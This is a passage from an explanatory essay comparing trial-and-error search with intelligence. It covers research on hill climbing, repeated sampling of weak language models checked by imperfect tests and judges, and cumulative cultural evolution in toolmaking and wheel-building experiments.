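Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that real problems are not evenly distributed but denies that this alone justifies any particular method. The searcher also needs a reason to think the method fits the problems that occur. If hill climbing beats random search on some problems, it must lose by the same total amount on the others, and we can't tell from the unevenness alone which kind we have.

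Wolpert applies the argument even to the habit of trusting what has worked. Researchers often choose between learning methods by testing them on data held back from training, then using the winner. Always using the loser would work equally well on average over all possible problems. Hardly anyone would do this, and Wolpert doesn't recommend it, but he points out that nobody has managed to formally state the assumption that makes it foolish.

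This matters for the comparison with intelligence because trial and error always depends on assumptions. A hill climber relies on good candidates having good neighbours, and a baker who repeats a successful recipe relies on the oven behaving tomorrow as it does today. Such assumptions can be modest and still very useful, as the K = 0 case shows. The theorem covers only the number of trials, so one method may still need less computing or do less damage than another.

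### Exploring, exploiting and getting off a local peak

Every searcher has to choose between "exploration of new possibilities and the exploitation of old certainties", as the organisation theorist James March put it in a phrase quoted in *Cautious Exploitation*. A baker who tries something strange gives up a reliable loaf that day, but a baker who never experiments may spend years on a mediocre recipe.

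Researchers often study this choice with an imaginary row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player learns about a machine only by playing it, and even the best one often pays nothing. *Cautious Exploitation* distinguishes problems of discovery from problems of evaluation. Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament was a problem of discovery, because he had a great many materials to try but could see at once whether one glowed. A firm that changes how it develops products has a problem of evaluation, because a good process can still produce a product that fails.

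In the study's simulations, searchers with noisy feedback did best when they nearly always chose the option they currently believed to be best but changed their beliefs slowly. Suppose a player thinks that one machine pays out 80% of the time and another 60%. If each result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0% or 100%, a single loss lowers the first estimate to 72%, and the player switches only after three losses in a row. If each result moves it halfway, the player switches after one loss. Deliberate exploration was more useful in discovery problems, where a searcher who has found a satisfactory option gets no bad results to prompt further search.

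A hill climber on a local peak is in that position. It can start again from a random candidate, which Wolpert and Macready mention as an easy extension of the method. If each climb has a chance q of reaching a good enough peak, the searcher needs 1/q climbs on average. In the recipe with three changes, half of the eight possible starting loaves lead a thorough baker to the best one, so it takes two climbs on average. Restarting helps little with ten choices that all affect one another. Confirming a peak takes at least eleven loaves, the peak itself and its ten neighbours, so visiting all 93 peaks could take about as many loaves as there are recipes.

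Larger jumps can cross a valley, but there are many more of them to choose from. A candidate with 100 parts has 100 neighbours one change away and 166,750 within three changes. Chen and Tang proved that when K grows in proportion to N, the number of nearly best candidates grows exponentially, and that very many of them differ from one another in about half their parts. There are about 10²⁹ ways to change half of 100 parts. As the required score approaches the maximum, no series of smaller changes leads from one of these candidates to another without passing through worse ones. A searcher who takes small steps therefore has to accept worse results for a while, and may not find anything better.

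Several searchers can also climb at the same time from different starting points. This saves time but not trials, since ten bakers use ten times as much flour as one. If the searchers all start from the same popular recipe, they may all reach the same peak. The method in *Neural Thickets* also uses a single starting point, testing all its random changes in parallel, but it works because many nearby candidates are good.

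### How people decide what to try next

*Microfoundations of Adaptive Search in Complex Tasks* (Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi, 2023) describes three laboratory studies in which 335 people worked on a complex task. The participants differed in how long they persisted and how far they moved from earlier attempts. These differences were related to their creativity, attention to detail and executive functions (the abilities people use to plan and control what they do).

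An earlier draft, *Cognitive microfoundations of search*, reports results from 375 people, many of whom took part online. Each player had 25 attempts at a game with eight tiles, each with two possible positions, for a total of 256 combinations. After each attempt, the player saw a score between 18 and 42. Unlike the scores in the NK model, these followed a hidden rule that a player could work out. The researchers called a move local if it changed one tile, directed if it changed two tiles in a way that fitted the hidden rule, and undirected if it did anything else. About 53% of the moves were local, 18% directed and 29% undirected.

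Players who rated themselves as creative made fewer local moves and more undirected ones. Students in the laboratory who paid more attention to detail did the opposite, but the online players showed no such pattern. Among 39 participants who took cognitive tests, those with stronger executive functions made more local moves and fewer undirected ones, and those who could sustain their attention also made fewer undirected moves. Those who did well on a word-learning test made more directed moves, as we would expect if they were learning the rule. Working memory made no difference, perhaps because the screen showed the player's recent attempts.

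The draft makes 21 comparisons between abilities and types of move in 39 people, so about one should look significant by chance. The link between executive functions and local moves would remain significant after a correction for this, but the link between word learning and directed moves would not. The draft also analyses the kinds of moves people made, not their final scores, so it doesn't show that the more systematic players did better. In a landscape with local peaks, a player sometimes needs an undirected jump.

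Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TEC*, compared how people and language models recover from failure. They asked 46 people to answer 58 factual questions by searching the web, and recorded 5,370 trials. After each wrong answer, participants watched a replay of their own browsing, said what had gone wrong and wrote a plan for the next attempt. They could give up after five failures. The language models had up to five trials, with instructions to reflect on each failure.

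| | Right first time | Right within five trials | Recovered after a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.6% | 88.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, choosing its own searches and pages | 58.6% | 79.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, answering from search results | 50.0% | 72.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini without search | 34.5% | 55.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, choosing its own searches and pages | 50.0% | 64.8% | 29.6% |

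The best model did as well as people on the first trial but recovered less often after a failure. People's later search terms moved further from the meaning of the original question, while the models mostly reworded their earlier searches and so, in hill-climbing terms, stayed close to where they had started. One question asked who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes". A participant answered Gertrude Niesen, decided that they had misread the question, and found the right answer, Tamara Drasin, on the second trial. GPT-4o-mini with search results switched between Niesen and "Tamara" for five trials and never gave the surname.

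Both models in the comparison were small, and much stronger ones existed by the time the paper came out. The researchers had also picked questions that an earlier AI system, WebGPT, had got wrong. The best model's recovery rate is based on only 24 questions, 12 of which it eventually answered. That works out at about 16% per trial over four further trials, compared with 29% for people. Both figures are far below the first-trial rates, presumably because the remaining questions were harder. The success rates alone therefore don't show how much anyone learned from a failure, and the change in people's search terms is better evidence that people learned.

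## Many attempts by a weak language model against one by a strong one

Language models provide the most direct measurements of how far trial and error can substitute for intelligence. A model picks each word partly at random, so a researcher can ask a weak model the same question a hundred times and get a hundred different attempts, then use a test to choose one as the final answer. Computer scientists call this repeated sampling. They can compare its accuracy and price with those of a single attempt by a stronger model.

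### How coverage grows with the number of attempts

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the coverage is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that is right 5% of the time reaches 40% coverage in ten attempts and 95% in 59.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested an openly available model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults. The share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt per fault to 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one. At the study's prices, five attempts with DeepSeek were a practical substitute for one with a stronger model. They solved 29.6% of the faults for a total of $10.80, compared with 24.0% for $39 with one attempt by GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

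The same researchers raised the coverage of a tiny model, Pythia-160M, on a set of competition mathematics problems from 0.27% with one attempt per problem to 57% with 10,000. Some of this gain was probably lucky guessing, since they checked only the final answer, which is often a small number.

The formula is too optimistic when questions differ in difficulty. A model with a 10% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest is right 5% of the time on average. The formula predicts 95% coverage after 59 attempts, but the actual coverage is just under 50%. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the same mathematics set 27% of the time on average, so the formula predicts 96% coverage in ten attempts. The success rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

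### Rebuilding video games

High coverage is enough if the test accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The test for rebuilding the source code of old video games comes close to this. Publishers sell games as machine code, which a processor can run but people can hardly read. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* describes how hobbyists write new source code that must compile to the same machine code, byte for byte. A computer can compare the two automatically, so wrong attempts are easy to detect and reject.

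The work also divides into parts that can be finished separately. Hobbyists rebuild a game one function at a time. A function is a small piece of a program with its own job, and once it matches, it stays finished whatever happens to the next. Ashby's searcher had the same advantage when each switch had its own lamp.

That article tested language models on 60 functions from two existing projects. A sequel, *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, reports that an automated process built around a language model matched 74% of the benchmark functions, then 51% of *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with unusually large functions. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that by October 2026 AI had made this once very slow and difficult work so easy that a community of hobbyists was closing. *The game reverse engineering community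 is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that other groups have given up too.

None of this separates the effect of repeated attempts from that of better models. The check also covers only the machine code, so a function can match perfectly and still be hard for a person to follow.

### Why a flawed test sets a ceiling

Few tests are this strict. Programmers usually test a program on a limited set of inputs, so a wrong program can pass if it fails only on inputs outside that set.

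Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right and pass the test, and another 5% are wrong but also pass. If the system submits the first answer that passes, that answer will be wrong half the time, however many attempts it took to find it.

| Attempts | At least one right answer | Right answer submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 59 | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

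Iyengar gives the general formula. If an attempt is right and passes with probability a, and passes at all with probability s, the chance of submitting a right answer after k attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ).

As k grows, the second factor, which is the chance that at least one answer passes, approaches 1. The first factor, which is the share of passing answers that are right, stays the same.

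The test in this example rejects about 95% of wrong answers, so it isn't especially lax, but the weak model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones by 19 to 1. If a stronger model is right half the time and the same test catches its mistakes equally often, 95% of its passing answers will be right. A weak model therefore needs a much stricter test than a strong one to be equally reliable.

### Weak models and thin tests

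Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They let models retry until a program passed the original tests, then checked that program against much more thorough tests written by other researchers.

One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that turned decimals into whole numbers still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

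The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For several models, even the programs that passed were right less often than a single, unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o through repeated attempts, even with unlimited computing.

The study also gave one point for a working program, zero for no program, and a negative score for a faulty program that passed the tests. When the penalty for a faulty program was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even with no deduction for the attempts themselves. When the penalty was large enough, the best policy was to make no attempts.

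It may seem odd that extra attempts can make things worse, since each one is as good as the last. The reason is that easy exercises drop out early, and on the hard ones that remain, a passing answer is more likely to be a fluke. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the chance that a passing answer is wrong as

(1 − α)ε/ρ,

where α is the chance that an attempt is right, ε the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ the share of all attempts that pass. Let ε be 1%. If one attempt in ten passes, about 9% of the passing answers are wrong. If only one in fifty passes, about half are. When human experts re-marked passing answers in that study, they too found more false positives among those that had taken more attempts.

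Stroebl and colleagues used 2024 models and exercises whose original tests were known to check too little. Later work has confirmed the ceiling, but its results for weak models are less simple. Iyengar measured how often wrong answers pass the tests and found, on three sets of programming problems, that those from more capable models pass more often. Both findings can be true, because a strong model may make more convincing mistakes but far fewer of them. If a model is right 80% of the time and a fifth of its wrong answers pass, about 95% of its passing answers are right.

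### Producing a good answer and recognising it

The ceiling depends on the test used to choose among the attempts, so a better test can raise it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, gains from more attempts, and how much of that gain remains when an imperfect judge chooses among them. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. A proposed repair, or patch, counts as correct if it passes tests that neither the model nor the judge can see.

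A single attempt by nano solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts at each task, at least one patch was correct for 79.0% of the tasks. To choose a patch, the system first asked for several yes/no verdicts on each one and dropped any that received no yes. It then compared the remaining patches in pairs. Because a judge may favour whichever patch it sees first, the system showed each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same patch won both times. The patch with the most wins was correct for 76.4% of the tasks, a gain of 9.4 percentage points over a single attempt, out of a possible 12.

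The system still failed on 118 tasks. A better judge would have helped on only 13 of them, where the system had a correct patch but chose another. On the other 105, none of the eight patches was correct.

Producing a right answer and recognizing it are separate abilities. The thief with the stolen bank card can list all 10,000 codes but can't tell from the list which one is right. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove more generally that additional attempts from the same source need not contain any information about which attempt is good.

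More attempts didn't help much with the 105 tasks either. Going from eight attempts to sixteen raised coverage from 79.0% to 79.2%, which is one extra task. If every task had been equally hard, eight attempts with a 67% chance of success each would have solved more than 99.9% of them. As the number of attempts grows, coverage approaches the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving, and the remaining tasks are blind spots, which more sampling won't solve.

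Sixteen failures don't prove that a task is a blind spot, because a model with one chance in a thousand would usually fail sixteen times as well. But for anyone paying for the attempts, the difference between a blind spot and such a small chance hardly matters. Brown and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which none of eight Pythia models solved any problem from a set of programming contests in 10,000 attempts.

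A different model can help by solving problems the first one can't, but the two often fail on the same problems. Iyengar measured how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, solved each problem in the mathematics set, and found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates.

Eight attempts by nano scored about as well as a stronger model but didn't save money. With three comparisons per pair, Sunkaraneni and colleagues reached 76.2% at an estimated $1.10 per task, of which about 90 cents paid for the attempts and the rest for judging. The published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, are 76.4% and $1.05, though they come from a different set-up.

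### How many comparisons a weak judge needs

A judge need not be good to be useful, so long as it is slightly better than chance and the system can ask it many times. Say a judge who sees one right and one wrong answer picks the right one with probability ½ + σ. The number σ is the judge's edge. If the system takes a majority vote over r independent comparisons, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

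exp(−2rσ²).

For an error of at most 5%, the bound requires r to be at least ln 20/(2σ²), or about 1.5/σ². An edge of 0.04, meaning 54% accuracy, requires about 940 comparisons, and an edge of 0.09 requires about 185. The edge is squared because random errors average out slowly, so a judge with half the edge needs four times as many comparisons. The bound overestimates the true numbers, which are roughly 420 and 80, but the ratio is the same.

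Both edges come from the study of software repairs. The judge's edge was 0.04 when it saw only the patches, which another model, Qwen3.6-27B, had written, and 0.09 when it could also read the rest of the project's code. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6% with the same patches. By the formula, reading the code helped as much as making about five times as many comparisons.

In practice, extra comparisons stopped helping long before they reached the hundreds. Selecting among nano's patches with one comparison per pair solved 75.5% of the tasks, compared with 76.2% for three comparisons and 75.9% for fifteen. The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but a judge that has misunderstood the fault report will probably misunderstand it again.

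Asking different judges helps less than we might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) explains a formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. For this panel φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Since the formula approaches 1/φ as k grows, an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

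*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training.

A majority vote can even make matters worse. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. For such answers, adding votes makes a wrong verdict more likely. Voting still raises the ceiling on accuracy if it helps right answers more than wrong ones, as it did on a set of science questions but not on the mathematics problems.

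Some judges are also consistently wrong about what the task requires. In another experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, the model had to include certain concepts in a text. Choosing by comparison lowered its success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%, because the judges preferred other qualities. If a search rewards whatever a flawed judge likes, running it longer can make the results worse.

### Combining weak tests

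A system can give more weight to its better judges. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues did this with Weaver, a method they first released in 2025 and describe in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2026). They had 33 other models score 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

Weaver turns the judges' scores into yes/no votes, drops the least useful judges, and estimates the accuracy of the rest. It needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, because it relies mostly on how often the judges agree. If their errors are independent, two accurate judges will often agree because both tend to be right, while a judge that guesses will agree with the others only by chance.

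| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, first answer | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver's choice from 100 answers | 87.7% |
| o3-mini, first answer | 86.7% |
| At least one of 100 answers right | 91.9% |

With Weaver, Llama caught up with o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked judges gave only 69.1%, so the weighting mattered a great deal. The ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found applies to a fixed test, and Weaver improves the test, so the two results are consistent.

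Weaver assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which the studies of judges show is unrealistic. It worked well anyway, but each added judge helped less than the one before, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble with a harder mathematics competition, where few of the answers were right.

Part of Llama's gain came from the knowledge in the 33 judges, so this was not trial and error by one weak model alone. Running all the judges also takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained a single small model to imitate Weaver's verdicts. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computing for judging by more than 99.9%.

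Another way to save effort is to use a quick test first and a more reliable one only in doubtful cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy has two thresholds, provided the quick test's scores are calibrated, meaning that each score matches how often answers with that score are right. The system rejects answers that score below the lower threshold, accepts those that score above the upper one and sends the rest to the more reliable test. Calibrated scores can still be useless. If half of all answers are right, a test that gives every answer a 50% chance is calibrated but doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

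A system can also check an answer as the model writes it, so the model can correct an early mistake without starting again. But small errors in the checker can add up. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe a checker that slightly overrates one of two equally good choices at every step. If it overrates that choice by a fraction ε, the distortion after H steps is proportional to ε√H, so a 1% error can become serious over about 10,000 steps. They propose letting the model sometimes erase its latest steps and try again. They prove that for a broad class of checker errors, this stops the damage from growing with the length of the answer.

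### Retrying with and without verbal feedback

In all these cases, the model starts each attempt from scratch. Many systems instead use a method such as Reflexion, in which the model writes down what went wrong and reads its notes before trying again. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis and Arora, 2025) tested whether the notes are worth the added expense.

The study compared several methods on the same budget, letting each retry the problems it had not yet solved. The simplest were prompting the model for an answer directly and prompting it to reason step by step. The more elaborate ones were Reflexion and tree of thoughts, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning while evaluating them. The tasks were programming exercises, questions that require combining several facts, and the game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers.

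Plain step-by-step reasoning with retries generally solved the most problems for the money. In the game of 24, it solved 94% of the puzzles. Making the model's choices more random also helped, and at the highest setting GPT-4o-mini solved every puzzle with half the budget. This makes sense because repeating a failed attempt doesn't solve any more puzzles.

The comparison measured value for money at small budgets. Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion and tree of thoughts to overtake the simple methods on the programming exercises if the budget is larger. Retrying also requires knowing when to stop. Anyone can check whether a calculation comes to 24, but only the researchers had the correct answers to the factual questions, so a user would not know which attempt to keep.

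One likely reason the notes help so little is that the model writes them itself. The test shows only that the attempt failed, so the model has to guess why. Similarly, a baker who is told only that a loaf is bad, and not that it is dense, gets no new evidence by writing a page about the yeast. The notes also lengthen every later prompt, so each retry takes more compute than the last.

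## Improving a device without understanding it

Toolmakers usually start from a tool that already works, unlike a language model that samples a hundred answers and starts afresh each time. They copy the tool from a parent or neighbour, perhaps improve it a little, and pass it on. Over many generations, these small gains can add up to tools that no single person could have designed, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. This retention of improvements over many lifetimes raises the question of how much any one toolmaker has to understand.

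### Bows, kayaks and a lost expedition

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes what the Inuit of the central Arctic had to know to survive. For example, hunters needed powerful bows but had no dense, springy wood, only driftwood, horn and antler. They made short, curved bows and lashed a web of sinew to the back, the side that stretches when the archer draws. The design works because sinew resists stretching better than the other materials. Clothes, snow houses, lamps and harpoons each required their own techniques.

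In 1846, the British explorer Sir John Franklin and his crew became trapped in the ice at King William Island, in the homeland of the Netsilik Inuit. They had about two years to work out how to live there, but all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and his crew survived. Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone is not enough. The comparison is imperfect, because Franklin's crew may also have had lead poisoning from their tinned food.

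Stronger evidence comes from people who lost their ancestors' knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but couldn't make them. They had neither for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make both.

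Boyd and colleagues explain why it is much easier to improve a bow than to invent one. About half of very small random changes to an imperfect bow make it slightly better. A large change helps only if it goes in roughly the direction of the best design, and few large changes do. Someone who inherits a decent bow can therefore improve it by tinkering, but tinkering probably won't help someone who starts from a pile of driftwood.

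Copying also avoids the problem of credit assignment. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. It is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in the sinew. Only the plait matters, but you copy all three features. You get the better bow without finding out why it is better, though it is thicker than it needs to be.

Improvements can also be accidental. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to steady his kayak so that he could fire a gun from it. Trailing a line behind it failed, so he fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, but the plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied the plate badly and, out of embarrassment, hid it below the waterline, where it worked. Over fifty years of small changes, it became the modern kayak keel.

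### Copying or reasoning

Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, gives much more credit to reasoning about cause and effect. He argues that people invent tools and traps by "mental design" and fine-tune them by feedback within a lifetime. He cites a hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon, who had smoked out an armadillo's burrow and dug several holes by trial and error without finding the animal. One hunter then knotted a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, predicting that the noise would show where to dig. His companions dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once.

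Both sides agree that people reason and that people copy. They disagree about whether a tool can keep improving if its makers' understanding doesn't.

Boyd and colleagues also point out that copying by itself need not make a population better adapted. Copying spreads because it saves the copier the effort of learning. But as copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and what they copy is more likely to be out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and at that point the population is no better adapted than before anyone copied. To benefit the whole group, copying must also help people produce better tools through their own trials, for instance by letting each person start where the last one stopped.

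Field evidence suggests that good toolmakers understand only part of what they do. *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (ASU News, 2021) describes Jacob Harris and Brian Wood's interviews with 64 skilled bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The researchers asked how changes to a bow would affect it, such as whether a stronger pull would make the arrow faster, slower or neither. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. The men ranged in age from 15 to 77, but the older ones knew no more than the younger ones, so decades of making bows evidently don't teach a person everything about how bows work.

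Copying what seems to work can also preserve methods that don't work. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) passed instructions for solving a problem along chains of participants. They found that wasteful, ineffective solutions could arise and persist because they seemed plausible, much as bloodletting did.

### Twenty-five trials with a wheel

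Interviews with living toolmakers can't show whether understanding grew as the tool improved, because nobody recorded what earlier makers knew. Researchers can track both in the laboratory by treating a series of participants as generations. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes experiments in which paper aeroplanes flew farther and spaghetti towers got taller over successive attempts, even though a new person made each attempt and had no more time than the people before.

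Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2019. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions, which makes 20,736 possible designs. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student had five trials. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. Each student's pay depended partly on how well the next one did.

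The wheel's moment of inertia and centre of mass determine its speed. The moment of inertia is how hard the wheel is to set spinning, and it is lower when the weights are close to the axle. The centre of mass is the balance point, and the wheel picks up speed faster at first if this point starts above the axle and towards the downhill side. Moving weights outwards to shift the balance point also makes the wheel harder to spin, so there is a trade-off between the two.

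After the five trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. This is close to a direct measure of intelligence, in the sense of the ability to predict what will work.

| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, metres per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 | about 154 |
| Predictions right out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 | 10 |

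The wheels closed more than 70% of the gap to the best possible speed, but the students' predictions did not improve. With three possible answers to each question, a person guessing at random would have got 3.3 right on average. Part of the gain in speed may have come from avoiding wheels that failed to roll, which the analysis counted as having a speed of zero.

### When a theory narrows the search

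In another 14 chains, students could also write a short theory for the next person by completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed.

Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 a theory about the centre of mass, and 18 something irrelevant. Only six received a theory that covered both principles.

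An inherited theory affected what people tried. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the questions about inertia than students without a theory, but worse on those about the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. The likely reason is that people learned little about designs they hadn't tried, since students in the original chains who happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same uneven knowledge.

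The device depended on two principles, and the gain on one roughly cancelled the loss on the other. If a device depended on twenty, a theory about one could direct attention away from the other nineteen. The experiment provides little evidence of how much a correct and complete theory would help, because so few students inherited one.

### Did the students really learn nothing?

The psychologist François Osiurak read the study while he and his colleague Reynaud were writing *The elephant in the room*, a paper it contradicted. The paper suggests that explanations of cumulative culture have focused on social abilities, such as teaching and imitation, and neglected technical ones. The missing ability, which Osiurak calls technical reasoning, is a feel for how physical objects behave. A person can have it without being able to put it into words.

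In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak explains that his team found a flaw in the knowledge test. For each pair of wheels, students could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time. This would have lowered everyone's score and reduced a three-point improvement to about two points. The flaw would not by itself have hidden an improvement completely, but a smaller improvement is easier to miss in a study of only 14 chains.

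The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the misleading option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time, both understanding and speed rose over the generations. A follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, found the same pattern when participants received only partial or degraded information from the person before them.

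These results show that understanding can grow as a device improves, but not that understanding causes the improvement. The improvement may instead help people understand the device, since someone who inherits two fast wheels has better examples to learn from. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd reply that they claimed only that a device can improve without its users understanding it better, not that reasoning plays no role. They add that laboratory devices are so simple that people can learn far more by looking at them than by looking at a kayak, for example.

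In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Everyone passed on a written theory as well as two designs. Some participants also had to explain their reasoning aloud, and others passed on their best two designs instead of their last two. The wheels improved as before, and neither change made a clear difference.

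The researchers scored each theory from 0 to 4, and the average rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. People who wrote better theories also tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the knowledge test were unrelated to either. Högberg and colleagues conclude that it was the wrong test, because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. A person might know where to put the next weight but not which of two unfamiliar wheels would be faster. If so, the Lille test did not measure some tacit understanding.

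But better theories aren't clear evidence of better understanding either. Each participant read the previous person's theory before writing a new one, so the theories could have improved through copying and small corrections, just as the wheels did. A student can repeat a correct sentence about inertia without being able to use it to predict anything.

The participants also knew something before they started. In Lille, most of the wheels had their centre of mass either in the middle or in the upper quarter on the downhill side, where it helps. Blind choices would have scattered it all over the wheel. The students' intuitions kept them away from many poor designs, which matters when a chain can try only 25 of the 20,736 possible designs. The Lille experiment is evidence that retention can make up for a lack of growth in understanding, but it doesn't show how far people would get with no understanding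 to begin with.

The wheel's simplicity makes the result harder to interpret. Derex and his colleagues considered the wheel a strict test of their theory because two principles should be easy to understand, yet most students did not grasp both. But a device that depends on only two things is also easy to improve without understanding it. A bow has many more dimensions, and no one has repeated the experiment with anything that complicated.

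### What gets lost between people

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chains of people do better than one person who has the same total time. In the study, 570 students played a computer game in which players combine materials into tools and use the tools to build a totem pole. Some students played four 25-minute sessions on separate days. Others formed chains of four, and each played one session. Every new session began with the list of recipes discovered so far by that student or chain.

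The students who came back did much better than the chains. By the fourth session, they needed 3.2 minutes to rebuild what they already had, compared with 8.7 minutes for a newcomer with a shorter list. The list also contained only successes, so a newcomer could waste time retrying failed combinations, at least some of which a returning player remembered.

Retention therefore works better within one person than between several, at least over a hundred minutes. A chain has the advantage of continuing after any one member stops. But if each generation has more to learn than the last, people may eventually spend all their time catching up instead of improving anything.

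A recipe is enough while conditions stay the same, but when they change, some understanding of why it worked becomes more valuable. In the fishing game in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, each player in a chain passed advice to the next. In a stable environment, players mostly passed on which bait to use. In a changing environment, they came to pass on which fish to aim for, which remained useful when the right bait changed. Only the chains in the stable environment improved over six generations.

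### Novices with a box of eggs

*The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, 2009) compares people who know a task well with people who don't, which the wheel experiments do not. Each of 28 students at Stanford had 25 minutes to design a device to protect a raw egg from a fall, using pipe cleaners, rubber bands, wooden sticks, foam and paper. Half of them received a full carton of eggs, and the researchers encouraged them to test their designs every few minutes. The others could not test. Everyone then had 15 minutes to build a final version from fresh materials, and the researchers dropped it from one foot, two feet and so on until the egg broke.

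| Average height survived | Could test | Could not test |
|---|---|---|
| Had done an egg drop before | 8.7 feet | 3.8 feet |
| Had never done one | 4.3 feet | 2.8 feet |

Novices who could test their designs did about as well as experienced people who couldn't. Each group had only roughly six to eight people, so this doesn't prove that the two were equal, but a few test drops seem to have made up for a lack of experience. The testers had also built their designs several times, so some of their advantage may have come from practice in building. The experienced group's experience came largely from egg drops in earlier classes.

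Testing added 4.9 feet to the drop an egg could survive for experienced people, compared with 1.5 for novices. The difference wasn't statistically significant in such a small study, but we would expect it if knowledge helps people interpret a failure. One participant kept the egg in a wooden frame that jabbed and cracked it. Despite plenty of feedback, he never worked out that the frame was the problem. He added a platform and a parachute instead, and his final design survived a drop of only one foot.

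Most testers also stayed with their first idea and improved it, which can leave a searcher at a local optimum. Some insisted that no other design was possible, although the study's designs included parachutes, stilts and padded boxes.

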